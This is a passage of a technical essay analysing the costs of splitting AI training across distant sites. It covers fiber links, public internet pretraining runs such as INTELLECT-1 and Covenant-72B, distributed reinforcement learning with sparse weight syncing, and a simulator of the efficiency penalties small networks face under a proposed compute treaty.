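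The industry calls these long-distance connections "scale-across" networks. Researchers from Ohio State University discussed them at the Supercomputing 2026 conference in November, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment for them. Some newer network hardware can also do part of a synchronization, leaving less work for the processors. But chips are still gaining speed faster than networks, and long links remain subject to delays, congestion and lost data.

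Congestion particularly harms synchronized training because every chip waits for the last data to arrive. Ordinary long-distance switches store bursts of traffic in large buffers, which makes delays longer and less predictable. Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* describes equipment that instead adjusts its sending rate to the distance between sites. At 10 km, the equipment achieved up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet.

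That test measured only the network, and the gain in a training run could be much smaller. If waiting for data adds 4% to a run's time, sending the data 1.9 times as fast saves only about 2%.

The table compares these links by the time they would need to send one 16-bit update for a 340-billion-parameter model, leaving out latency:

| Link | Bandwidth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Small site in Rahman's model | 100 Mbps | 15 hours |
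| Google's four-region test of Decoupled DiLoCo | 2 to 5 Gbps | 18 to 45 minutes |
| Microsoft's AI WAN | up to 400 Tbps | 14 milliseconds |
| Microsoft's link between neighboring sites | 1 Pbps | 5 milliseconds |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 6 Pbps | 1 millisecond |

The figure for the AI WAN is a best case, because 400 Tbps may be the capacity of the whole network rather than of a single route. At these speeds, the time a signal takes to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta, at least 5.6 milliseconds, also matters.

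### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's 10 GW design shows how far ordinary synchronization could scale with enough fiber. The design would power about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million chips. Its hypothetical training run takes 100 days and uses 2,000 trillion tokens to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

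The sites form a ring and pass partial sums around it in both directions. Each link then has to carry about one full update in each direction per step:

time to synchronize ≈ (parameters × 16 bits) ÷ bandwidth + latency

(72 trillion × 16 bits) ÷ 6 Pbps + 24 milliseconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

Exchanging gradients would take 4.5% as long as a step, so the run would take at most five extra days. This estimate assumes the chips stop and wait for the whole exchange, so sending gradients during the calculation would reduce the delay.

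The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller training runs. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, 63 million tokens, the same chips would finish a step in 0.28 seconds. If they then waited 0.22 seconds for each exchange, the run would take almost 80% longer. More bandwidth could cut the delay to about 9% at best, because signals would still take 24 milliseconds to travel around the network.

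The bandwidth needed also depends on the type of model. A conventional model with the same computation per token would need an eighteenth as much, because its updates would cover 4 trillion parameters instead of 72 trillion.

A capacity of 6 Pbps is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It would take about 120 pairs of fibers, each carrying 64 channels of 800 Gbps. Epoch AI's estimates for the network and the rest of the project are:

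| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the cable underground | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | $32 million |
| Optical switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The network would cost $410 million in total, which is 0.5% of the construction cost, or 0.2% if the chips are included. Even if it cost five times as much, it would add less than 1% to the cost of the whole project. The estimate leaves out amplifiers along the route, but Epoch AI expects them to add at most $5 million.

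### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Although the extra time and cost are small, Epoch AI expects companies to choose single campuses where they can. Every long-distance link is another thing that can fail, and engineers have to coordinate the work and save the model's state at many places. Companies that split training also need permits from several states for the cables, and workers and materials at every site. A single campus can run any training method designed for separate sites, while a future method that needs more communication might work only on one campus. The data center company Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW.

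The main reason to split a training run is the difficulty of supplying enough electricity to one site. Power companies hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than planned. In the United States, applications to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months. Even the country's largest transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Smaller sites can use existing spare capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers that reduced their power use for 22 hours a year.

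Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about 1 GW, and networks of sites for projects above 10 GW. The sites in those networks would still have hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Epoch AI sees little benefit in using more than 1,000 very small sites, except perhaps to conceal them.

### What dedicated fiber would cost small sites

Small hidden sites could not copy this approach cheaply, because laying a cable costs about the same however many chips it serves. At Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometer, 50 km of new cable would cost $2.7 million. The price of the Colossus hardware works out to $35,000 per chip. The table compares the two costs for sites of different sizes, leaving out switches and the fiber itself:

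| Chips at the site | Cost of the chips | Laying 50 km of cable, relative to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $560,000 | 480% |
| 2,000 | $70 million | 4% |
| 30,000 | $1.05 billion | 0.3% |

Medium data centers could therefore afford their own fiber, but at a site with 16 chips, even 10 km of new cable would cost nearly as much as the chips. Renting existing fiber could be cheaper. Kryś and colleagues mention that the United States has a lot of unused fiber, which big companies could use to connect distant data centers. A small site would benefit only if such a cable already ran nearby.

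Small sites would also need more bandwidth per chip, because they divide the batch into smaller parts. In Epoch AI's design, an average site processes 48 million tokens between synchronizations. In the 90-billion-parameter example, each of ten small sites processes one million tokens and needs a 400 Gbps link to keep its chips working 92% of the time. If 1,000 sites shared the same total batch, each would finish its part in under a second and need 40 Tbps to keep its chips equally busy.

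The low penalties at Nvidia and in Epoch AI's design are therefore evidence about large sites with dedicated links, which are hard to hide. Small sites on ordinary internet connections would have to use local steps and compression instead.

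## Public training runs over the internet

Several groups have pretrained large models over the internet using local steps, compressed updates or both. In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers called it the largest such run. It took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in the proposed treaty that Rahman discusses. The developers' reports show more about time lost to waiting than about lost quality, because neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B has a single-site counterpart trained on the same data.

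The table summarizes the three main runs. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) provides the details of INTELLECT-1. Most of the rest comes from Lidin and colleagues, who developed Covenant-72B and tested all three models. The FLOP totals assume 6 operations per parameter per token, and dashes mark missing figures.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
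| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Date | October to November 2024 | 2025 | Published March 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Sites and chips | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centers | – | Up to 20 sites, most with eight B200s |
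| Links | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | Internet | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up (see below) |
| Method | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit updates | DeMo, H = 1 | SparseLoCo, H = 30, 146-fold compression |
| Share of time spent computing | 83% worldwide, 96% within the US | – | 94.5% |
| Centrally trained models for comparison | LLaMA-7B and 13B (4.2 and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP) | LLaMA-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) | K2 (5.5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
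| Result | Between the two on two of three tests, below both on the other | Lower on all seven tests | Higher on three of seven tests |

### INTELLECT-1

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which four workers on different continents trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model, synchronizing every 500 local steps, or about every 67.5 minutes. Prime Intellect then used DiLoCo to train a model nine times as large, with a more cautious 100 local steps between synchronizations, which took each server about 38 minutes. Synchronizing less often and sending 8-bit updates together cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

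Jaghouar and colleagues measured how the location of the servers affected the run:

| Location of servers | Median synchronization time | Share of time spent computing | Share of peak chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synchronization | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

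Meta reached 38 to 43% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025). But Llama 3 was a much larger model than INTELLECT-1 and trained on far more chips, so the 43.3% that INTELLECT-1 reached without synchronization is a better baseline.

The connections were faster than those in Rahman's model of small sites. Completing an exchange among 14 servers in 469 seconds requires about 320 Mbps per server. At 100 Mbps, the same exchange would take 25 minutes, and the chips would compute about 60% of the time. The connections were also unreliable. Some worldwide exchanges took twice the median time, and fast links could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the links and rearranging the ring in which the servers passed data. The private network joining the servers was also a bottleneck, especially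 between continents.

The 83% figure excludes interruptions. The last phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 46 minutes each, the rounds would have taken 30 days, but the run took 42. On this estimate, the chips computed for about 58% of the calendar time.

When a server joined, the team paused the others for 30 to 60 minutes while the new server downloaded the model, because letting servers join during training had caused small jumps in the loss. Once, four of twelve servers dropped out at the same time, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

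### Nous Research and Consilience 40B

Nous Research began with a 15-billion-parameter test in 2024, according to its announcement *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. It then built Psyche, a network that joins computers in different data centers, and used it to train Consilience 40B. The run used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

The resulting model performed poorly in Lidin and colleagues' tests. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and did worse than both INTELLECT-1 and LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests. LLaMA-2-7B was trained with less than a third as much computation.

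The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the compression method, the training data or the timing of the last checkpoint made them low. DeMo had matched an ordinary optimizer with standard settings in small experiments, so it would be surprising if the method alone were the cause. Many developers finish pretraining with a phase of better data and smaller steps, and a checkpoint saved before such a phase can score much lower than a finished model.

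The last Consilience checkpoint on the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page dates from August 2025, and models with 4 billion parameters followed it. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run proved large-scale training over the internet was possible. It planned to concentrate on performance next and to start by comparing mixtures of training data on small models, which suggests that it saw room for improvement in the data.

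Nous Research also turned to fine-tuning existing models, which takes far less computation than pretraining. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its run and rewarded contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor. At least 70 contributors took part over the course of the run. In each round, a site trained for 20 minutes, then uploaded its compressed update to cloud storage for the other sites to download. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average, so sites spent 94.5% of their time training.

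The reported exchange time is too short for the reported bandwidth. Each site sent one entry in 64, at 14 bits each, so an update for 72 billion parameters is about 15.8 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 Mbps would take 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. With those links, the chips would compute about 62% of the time. If the limits were actually in megabytes per second, they would be eight times higher, and most of the discrepancy would disappear. The reported 94.5% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary internet connections. At 100 Mbps in each direction, the same exchange would take 52 minutes and the chips would compute only 28% of the time.

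The 94.5% leaves out two other losses. One is slow computing within the 20 minutes. The batch size and number of steps imply that the chips reached about 24% of the B200's peak speed, while the H100s in INTELLECT-1 reached 36 to 41% of theirs. Some sites may have finished their steps early and waited, and that wait would count as computing time.

The other loss of efficiency comes from unused work. An average of 24.4 sites submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 contributed to the model, so nearly a third of the updates went unused. This was because a program called Gauntlet rejected updates that seemed faulty or copied, and kept spare sites ready to replace any that left. Gauntlet tested whether updates lowered the model's loss on small samples of text. A developer that controlled every site would have less need for these checks, though it might still want spare sites.

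The changing number of contributors also affected the training settings. Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule that ends when the model has seen all its data. Participation was lower than planned, so Covenant AI had to extend the schedule by holding the rate constant for 13,500 steps. The loss later stopped improving around step 110,000, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

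Covenant-72B is nevertheless the closest real example of training at small sites. Each site's eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, slightly more than the 16 in Rahman's model, and have enough memory for a 72-billion-parameter model. But the run had at most 20 replicas, so each site could process 393,000 tokens per step. The run therefore avoided most of the harm of dividing a batch among hundreds or thousands of replicas.

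### The 107-billion-parameter claim

In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs calls its DiLoCoX model, which at 107 billion parameters is larger than Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized AI model on record. The underlying experiment was a short test of speed and stability. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ran for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size needs about 2.1 trillion tokens. With 125 local steps per round at the start, 4,000 steps allow only about 32 synchronizations, too few to show whether the method works over a full run.

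The experiment used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers, with software limiting the links between servers to 1 Gbps. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, the basis for the claimed 357-fold speedup. That is about 5% of the chips' peak speed, and at that rate, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens in the Covenant-72B run would take more than nine years.

The quality comparison, a loss of 4.20 for DiLoCoX against 3.90 for ordinary training, also needs care. Ordinary training managed only 10.4 tokens per second over the slow links. At that speed, 4,000 steps of even 100,000 tokens each would take over a year, so Qi and colleagues must have either used tiny batches or measured ordinary training's loss over faster links. More than half of the gap came from compression, since removing it lowered DiLoCoX's loss to 4.02. Both models were also very early in training. A model with 1.3 billion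 parameters reached 4.06 with ordinary training in the same number of steps, though it had a different design.

0G Labs advertises 1,000-fold compression of the updates. Most of that comes from synchronizing only once every 125 steps, and compression made each update about eight times smaller. In a longer article, *DiLoCoX*, the company acknowledges that the run was a proof of concept on simulated links.

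The March press release also announced that 0G Labs had started retraining the model in public and would release the weights. *0G's first proprietary AI model is live*, from May 2026, instead announces a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.6, an existing model with 35 billion parameters. That model therefore provides no evidence about pretraining at 107 billion parameters.

### What the quality comparisons can show

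Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning on the three internet-trained models and three centrally trained ones. The last column gives an estimate of how much computation each model took relative to a LLaMA 2 model with the same average score. The estimate is based on the two LLaMA 2 models, on the assumption that the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation.

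| Model | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests | Computation relative to LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 | 0.85 |
| K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 1 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 1.6 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 | Nearly 60 |

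At face value, splitting slightly reduced the compute needed to train Covenant-72B, raised it by 60% for INTELLECT-1 and multiplied it by almost 60 for Consilience. Splitting alone cannot explain such a wide range. Training recipes can make a large difference even between models trained centrally. In Jaghouar and colleagues' comparison, LLaMA-7B scored 35.1% on MMLU and MPT-7B scored 26.8%, although both had 7 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens.

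Covenant-72B probably benefited from training on newer, more carefully filtered web text than LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant AI ended training with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data, over a quarter of them instructions, which improved the model's results on harder tests. Lidin and colleagues attribute its lower scores on HellaSwag and similar tests mainly to differences in data and training recipe. The same differences could explain its lead on MMLU and could mask a penalty from splitting the training.

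The fine-tuned versions are just as hard to compare. Covenant-72B's chat model scored higher than K2's on the instruction-following test IFEval (64.7% against 45.5%) but lower on the mathematics test GSM8K (63.9% against 79.0%). Such uneven results mostly reflect what each team included in its fine-tuning data.

Epoch AI instead compared INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of similar age trained with a similar amount of computation. The two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. That suggests a modest efficiency penalty, but Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, and a general model trained with the same computation might have scored higher.

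These comparisons show that a 72-billion-parameter model trained at 20 distant sites can match centrally trained models from a few years earlier, but they do not show whether the efficiency penalty is 10% or a factor of two. The small controlled experiments are better evidence for the size of the penalty, although they do not show how much it shrinks in larger models.

### Growth and the gap to frontier models

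In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around 2031.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to prevent this. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication with only two basic techniques, 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the entries in 4 bits each would allow a model eight times as large, and therefore a run with 64 times the computation if the number of training tokens grew in proportion. Covenant-72B was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 but trained on about the same number of tokens, so it used only eight times the computation.

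The main obstacle in Epoch AI's view is obtaining enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data center held less than 2% of them, but volunteer networks can use only a small part of the rest. Epoch AI compares them with two other networks that relied on many independent owners:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
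- Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the current growth for three to six years. Frontier companies are unlikely to contribute, because they can afford more efficient data centers of their own. Epoch AI therefore thinks these networks are unlikely to match frontier runs this decade, and expects some loss of quality even if they do.

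Epoch AI understates the gap between the network that trained Covenant-72B and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. It puts the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than Fairwater's. But Lidin and colleagues' settings give about 8 × 10¹⁶ with 20 sites, nearly 4,000 times less than Fairwater's. The lower speed also fits Epoch AI's estimate of room for 30-fold growth, since Folding@home's peak was 30 times that speed.

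The runs in the first table suggest that growth has slowed. The largest run grew eightfold in the 16 months between the end of INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and the publication of Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold per year. At that rate, internet training would keep pace with frontier runs without closing the gap. This estimate rests on very few runs, and a single larger one would change it. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, an opinion article from July 2026, calls Covenant-72B a record for model size. The 8-billion-parameter run that Pluralis finished in 2026 took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1.

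Some of the companies have also moved away from pretraining over the internet. Prime Intellect followed INTELLECT-1 with INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, and it later trained INTELLECT-3 centrally. Nous Research and 0G Labs turned to fine-tuning other companies' models.

Epoch AI's doubts mainly concern networks that depend on volunteers or many independent owners. A company or government that bought its own chips for hundreds of small sites would not need to recruit participants, but it would pay for all the extra computation itself.

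## Reinforcement learning across many sites

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This phase is much easier to split across sites than pretraining, because most of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do without communicating with the others.

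In GRPO, a common algorithm for this phase, the model attempts each problem several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If correct attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

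The sites return only text and scores. A batch of 4,096 attempts across all sites, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, takes up about 164 MB at 4 bytes per token. The 16-bit weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up more than 60 GB, and every site regularly needs a new version, so nearly all the traffic is new weights.

### Why generation takes most of the chip time

Epoch AI points out that generation takes more chip time than training, even though generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each one.

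Some attempts also contribute nothing to training. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average, so the trainer discards the group. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 44% of groups, so the sites must generate 1.8 groups for each useful one. At a success rate of 1%, they must generate 6.7. Harder problems therefore increase generation's share of the work.

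### One asynchronous cycle

In the simplest arrangement, the sites wait while the trainer updates the model, and the trainer waits while they generate. Asynchronous reinforcement learning overlaps the two. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect did this over the internet:

1. A central training cluster finishes a step and sends the new weights, in pieces, to a network of relay servers.
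2. The generating sites download the pieces and load the new weights.
3. Each site attempts the problems assigned to it, scores the attempts by checking answers or running test programs, and uploads them.
4. A trusted server checks that the site used the right model and did not cut attempts short.
5. The trainer takes its next step once it has enough groups with differing scores.

In an experiment with fairly short attempts, distributing the weights took 14 minutes on average. The sites needed another 22 minutes to return a full batch, and the trainer took 22 minutes per step. If these stages ran one after another, they would take 58 minutes, and the trainer would work 38% of the time. Because the stages overlapped, the trainer was hardly ever idle.

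In the main run, which had longer attempts, a batch was ready 29 minutes after the weights arrived, while the trainer needed only 21 minutes per step. Jaghouar and colleagues still report almost no idle time, which is possible if the sites had started on a batch before the new weights reached them.

### Generating with old weights

Overlap means the model is trained on attempts by an earlier version of itself. INTELLECT-2 used attempts from two steps earlier. Each step included eight weight updates, so the weights that produced the attempts were about 16 updates old.

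Old weights should do less harm in reinforcement learning than stale updates do in pretraining, because only the text is old. A correct solution from a slightly older model is still correct, and the trainer calculates a fresh gradient from it. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and its scores rose as fast as in synchronized training. Attempts in that test had at most 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about large models that write much longer attempts.

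Longer delays need more care. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe how Prime Intellect's next model corrected for the difference between the generating model and the current one. The trainer weights each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability when generated

The trainer weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 counts 1.5 times as much. The trainer ignores tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5, and it discards any attempt generated by more than eight versions of the model. In early tests with a delay of eight steps, scores collapsed with the GSPO algorithm but not with the one the team was using, so the tolerable delay depends on the algorithm.

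### The INTELLECT-2 results

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Anyone with suitable hardware could generate attempts, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines. The experiments lasted two weeks and used 285,000 problems, most of them in mathematics.

Jaghouar and colleagues put the ratio of generation to training computation at 4.5 to 1 in their results and about 4 to 1 in their discussion. The ratio probably compares chip capacity. If it counted operations, the sites would have had to generate at least 13.5 tokens for every token the trainer used.

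| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains were small, and the score for following instructions fell. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of problems and to the starting model, which had little left to gain from this kind of training. The run shows that the method works over the internet. But like the public pretraining runs, it has no matching single-site run to compare with, so it doesn't show how much efficiency is lost by splitting the training across sites.

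### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, and scored well above INTELLECT-2 on both AIME tests. During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated attempts and 16 trained the model.

The design of the run suggests two technical reasons for returning to a single site. First, before reinforcement learning, the team used all 512 chips to fine-tune the model on example solutions. That work synchronizes at every step, as pretraining does, and the cluster had 400 Gbps links for it. Second, the weights were larger than INTELLECT-2's. At 16 bits they total 212 GB, which would take 48 minutes to distribute at the 590 Mbps INTELLECT-2 achieved, while a training step took only 25 minutes. There may also have been a commercial reason, since Prime Intellect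 says in its *INTELLECT-3* announcement that it offers the same software and infrastructure on its platform.

Senghaas and colleagues ran each generating server independently and found that output grew in proportion to the number of servers. Nothing in the results suggests that generation needed a single cluster. Epoch AI expects the run's success to lead to larger runs over the internet.

### Sending only the changed weights

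Research from 2026 has eliminated much of the data transfer needed to distribute weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one update to the next.

The reason is rounding. The trainer keeps each weight at 32 bits, but the generating sites use a 16-bit copy. Near 0.1, neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.0005 apart, and a typical reinforcement learning update moves a weight by about 0.000003. Even if every update went in the same direction, the weight would take about 160 of them to reach the next 16-bit value. Each update therefore changes fewer than 1% of such weights in the copy. The saving depends on updates being this small, and pretraining updates are normally much larger.

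In Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, the trainer compares the new 16-bit weights with the previous ones and sends the positions and new values of those that changed. Each site overwrites those entries and ends up with an exact copy, so the model loses no quality. They tested it on 7-billion-parameter models, with generating sites around the world connected over the public internet. The average update was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, a 130-fold reduction. They calculate that with 50 seconds between updates, a site needs about 0.2 Gbps to stay busy 90% of the time, compared with 20 Gbps for full weights.

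Miahi works at Covenant AI, which has an interest in training over the internet, but others report similar savings. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes another exact method that sends about 100 times less data. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) cautions that a small transfer does not mean the whole update takes few resources, because several of these methods keep an extra copy of the model to find or apply the changes. It also describes SparrowRL, which sends changed weights to generating machines over long-distance networks.

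### Sending new weights to a small site

The table shows how long a site with a 100 Mbps connection would need to download each new version, assuming that sending only the changed weights makes the download 100 times smaller.

| Model | 16-bit weights | All weights | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 51 seconds |
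| 90 billion | 180 GB | 4 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 106 billion | 212 GB | 4.7 hours | 2.8 minutes |

If the trainer finishes a step every 25 minutes, as it did for INTELLECT-3, the uncompressed weights of the 90-billion-parameter model would be nearly ten steps old when they arrived and nearly twenty steps old when the next version replaced them. Both delays are longer than those in the tests above. If sites download only the changed weights, the download takes a tenth of the time of a step, and only a new site has to fetch a full copy.

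Sending only the changes to the weights also reduces the load on the relay servers. For 1,000 sites updated every 25 minutes, they would need to send a total of 9.6 Gbps instead of 960 Gbps.

### Memory, long attempts and the central trainer

Each site still has to hold the whole model to run it, but running a model takes far less memory than training it. A site with 16 H100s could hold about 90 billion parameters for training, but at 2 bytes per parameter it could hold almost 640 billion for running the model, minus the space needed for attempts in progress. Several sites could also share a larger model by dividing its layers among them. Epoch AI mentions that Prime Intellect did this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data.

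Long attempts cause another kind of delay. At 40 tokens per second, an attempt that reaches INTELLECT-3's limit of 65,536 tokens takes 27 minutes. If a server waits for its slowest attempt before starting new ones, most of its capacity sits idle near the end. Senghaas and colleagues avoided this by starting a new attempt whenever one finished, and by loading new weights in the middle of unfinished attempts. Without the mid-attempt updates, each step took more than twice as long. A small site could also load new weights mid-attempt if it downloaded the changes while generating.

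The trainer is the hardest part to divide because it has to hold the optimizer's data as well as the weights and synchronize its chips constantly. It also has to grow as sites are added. If 1,000 sites with 16 H100s each generated attempts, a 4 to 1 ratio of generating to training capacity would require a trainer equivalent to 4,000 H100s, which is a medium-sized data center.

Miahi and Belilovsky also tested splitting the trainer. Four workers each took up to eight local steps, as in DiLoCo, then sent only the changes large enough to alter the 16-bit weights and stored the rest as error feedback. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each worker's update from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the method did as well as ordinary DiLoCo on mathematics problems. At the same compression ratio, an update for a 90-billion-parameter model would take 28 minutes to upload at 100 Mbps, which is acceptable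 if eight steps take over three hours. But rounds cannot be much longer, because the attempts come from the last shared weights and become staler as each worker's copy moves away from them. The tests used at most four workers.

### The effect on the total penalty

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limiting communication would barely slow this phase, because generation needs so little of it. The essay acknowledges that sending the model would cause delays. At 100 kilobytes per second, less than a hundredth of a 100 Mbps connection, even a 3 GB model takes more than eight hours to send. The essay expects delays of a few hours to do little harm, but the tests above cover only a handful of steps. It also acknowledges that the model would learn less if the sites could return only their best attempts, and cites an experiment in which performance began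 to fall when the trainer used one attempt in 16.

How much cheap generation lowers the cost of a whole model depends on how much computation goes into reinforcement learning, a figure that frontier companies rarely publish. For a given share, the total is:

total penalty = share × penalty in reinforcement learning + (1 − share) × penalty in pretraining

Suppose splitting triples the cost of pretraining and adds 10% to the cost of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the computation, training the model costs 2.8 times as much as it would at a single site. If it accounts for half, the multiple falls to about 2.1. Reinforcement learning's share may well be growing, since Senghaas and colleagues found that INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when they stopped training.

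## The total penalty for a network of small sites

Rahman built a simulator that combines the losses from local steps, compression, replicas and pipelines for a whole network of small sites. Rahman's figures imply that such a network needs 2.7 times the chip capacity to match a single-site run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 38 times to match one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose Technical Governance Team also wrote the proposed treaty, published Rahman's paper in May 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML lists it for 2026.

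### Four efficiency factors and one for overtraining

The model starts with the number of operations the chips perform, using the rule of 6 per parameter per token. It multiplies this by an efficiency, η, to get the number of operations that would be as useful at a single site:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | Source of the loss | Value in the modeled runs |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Many local steps between synchronizations | 0.90 to 0.98 |
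| η_comp | Compressed updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Compressed activations and waiting in a pipeline | 1 unless several sites share a replica |

The first factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of local steps and α shrinks as the model grows. At 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so taking 50 local steps wastes about 9% of the computation. Rahman calibrated this factor partly to measurements by Charles and colleagues, and also based the replica factor on those measurements.

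H has a stronger effect in Rahman's results than in this formula. Two of the modeled networks are identical except that one takes 19 local steps and the other 20. The formula predicts that the extra step will lower η by about 0.1%, but η falls by 1.6%, from 0.3698 to 0.3639. The replica factor therefore seems to depend on H as well, which fits the finding by Sarfi and colleagues that long rounds do more harm when there are many replicas.

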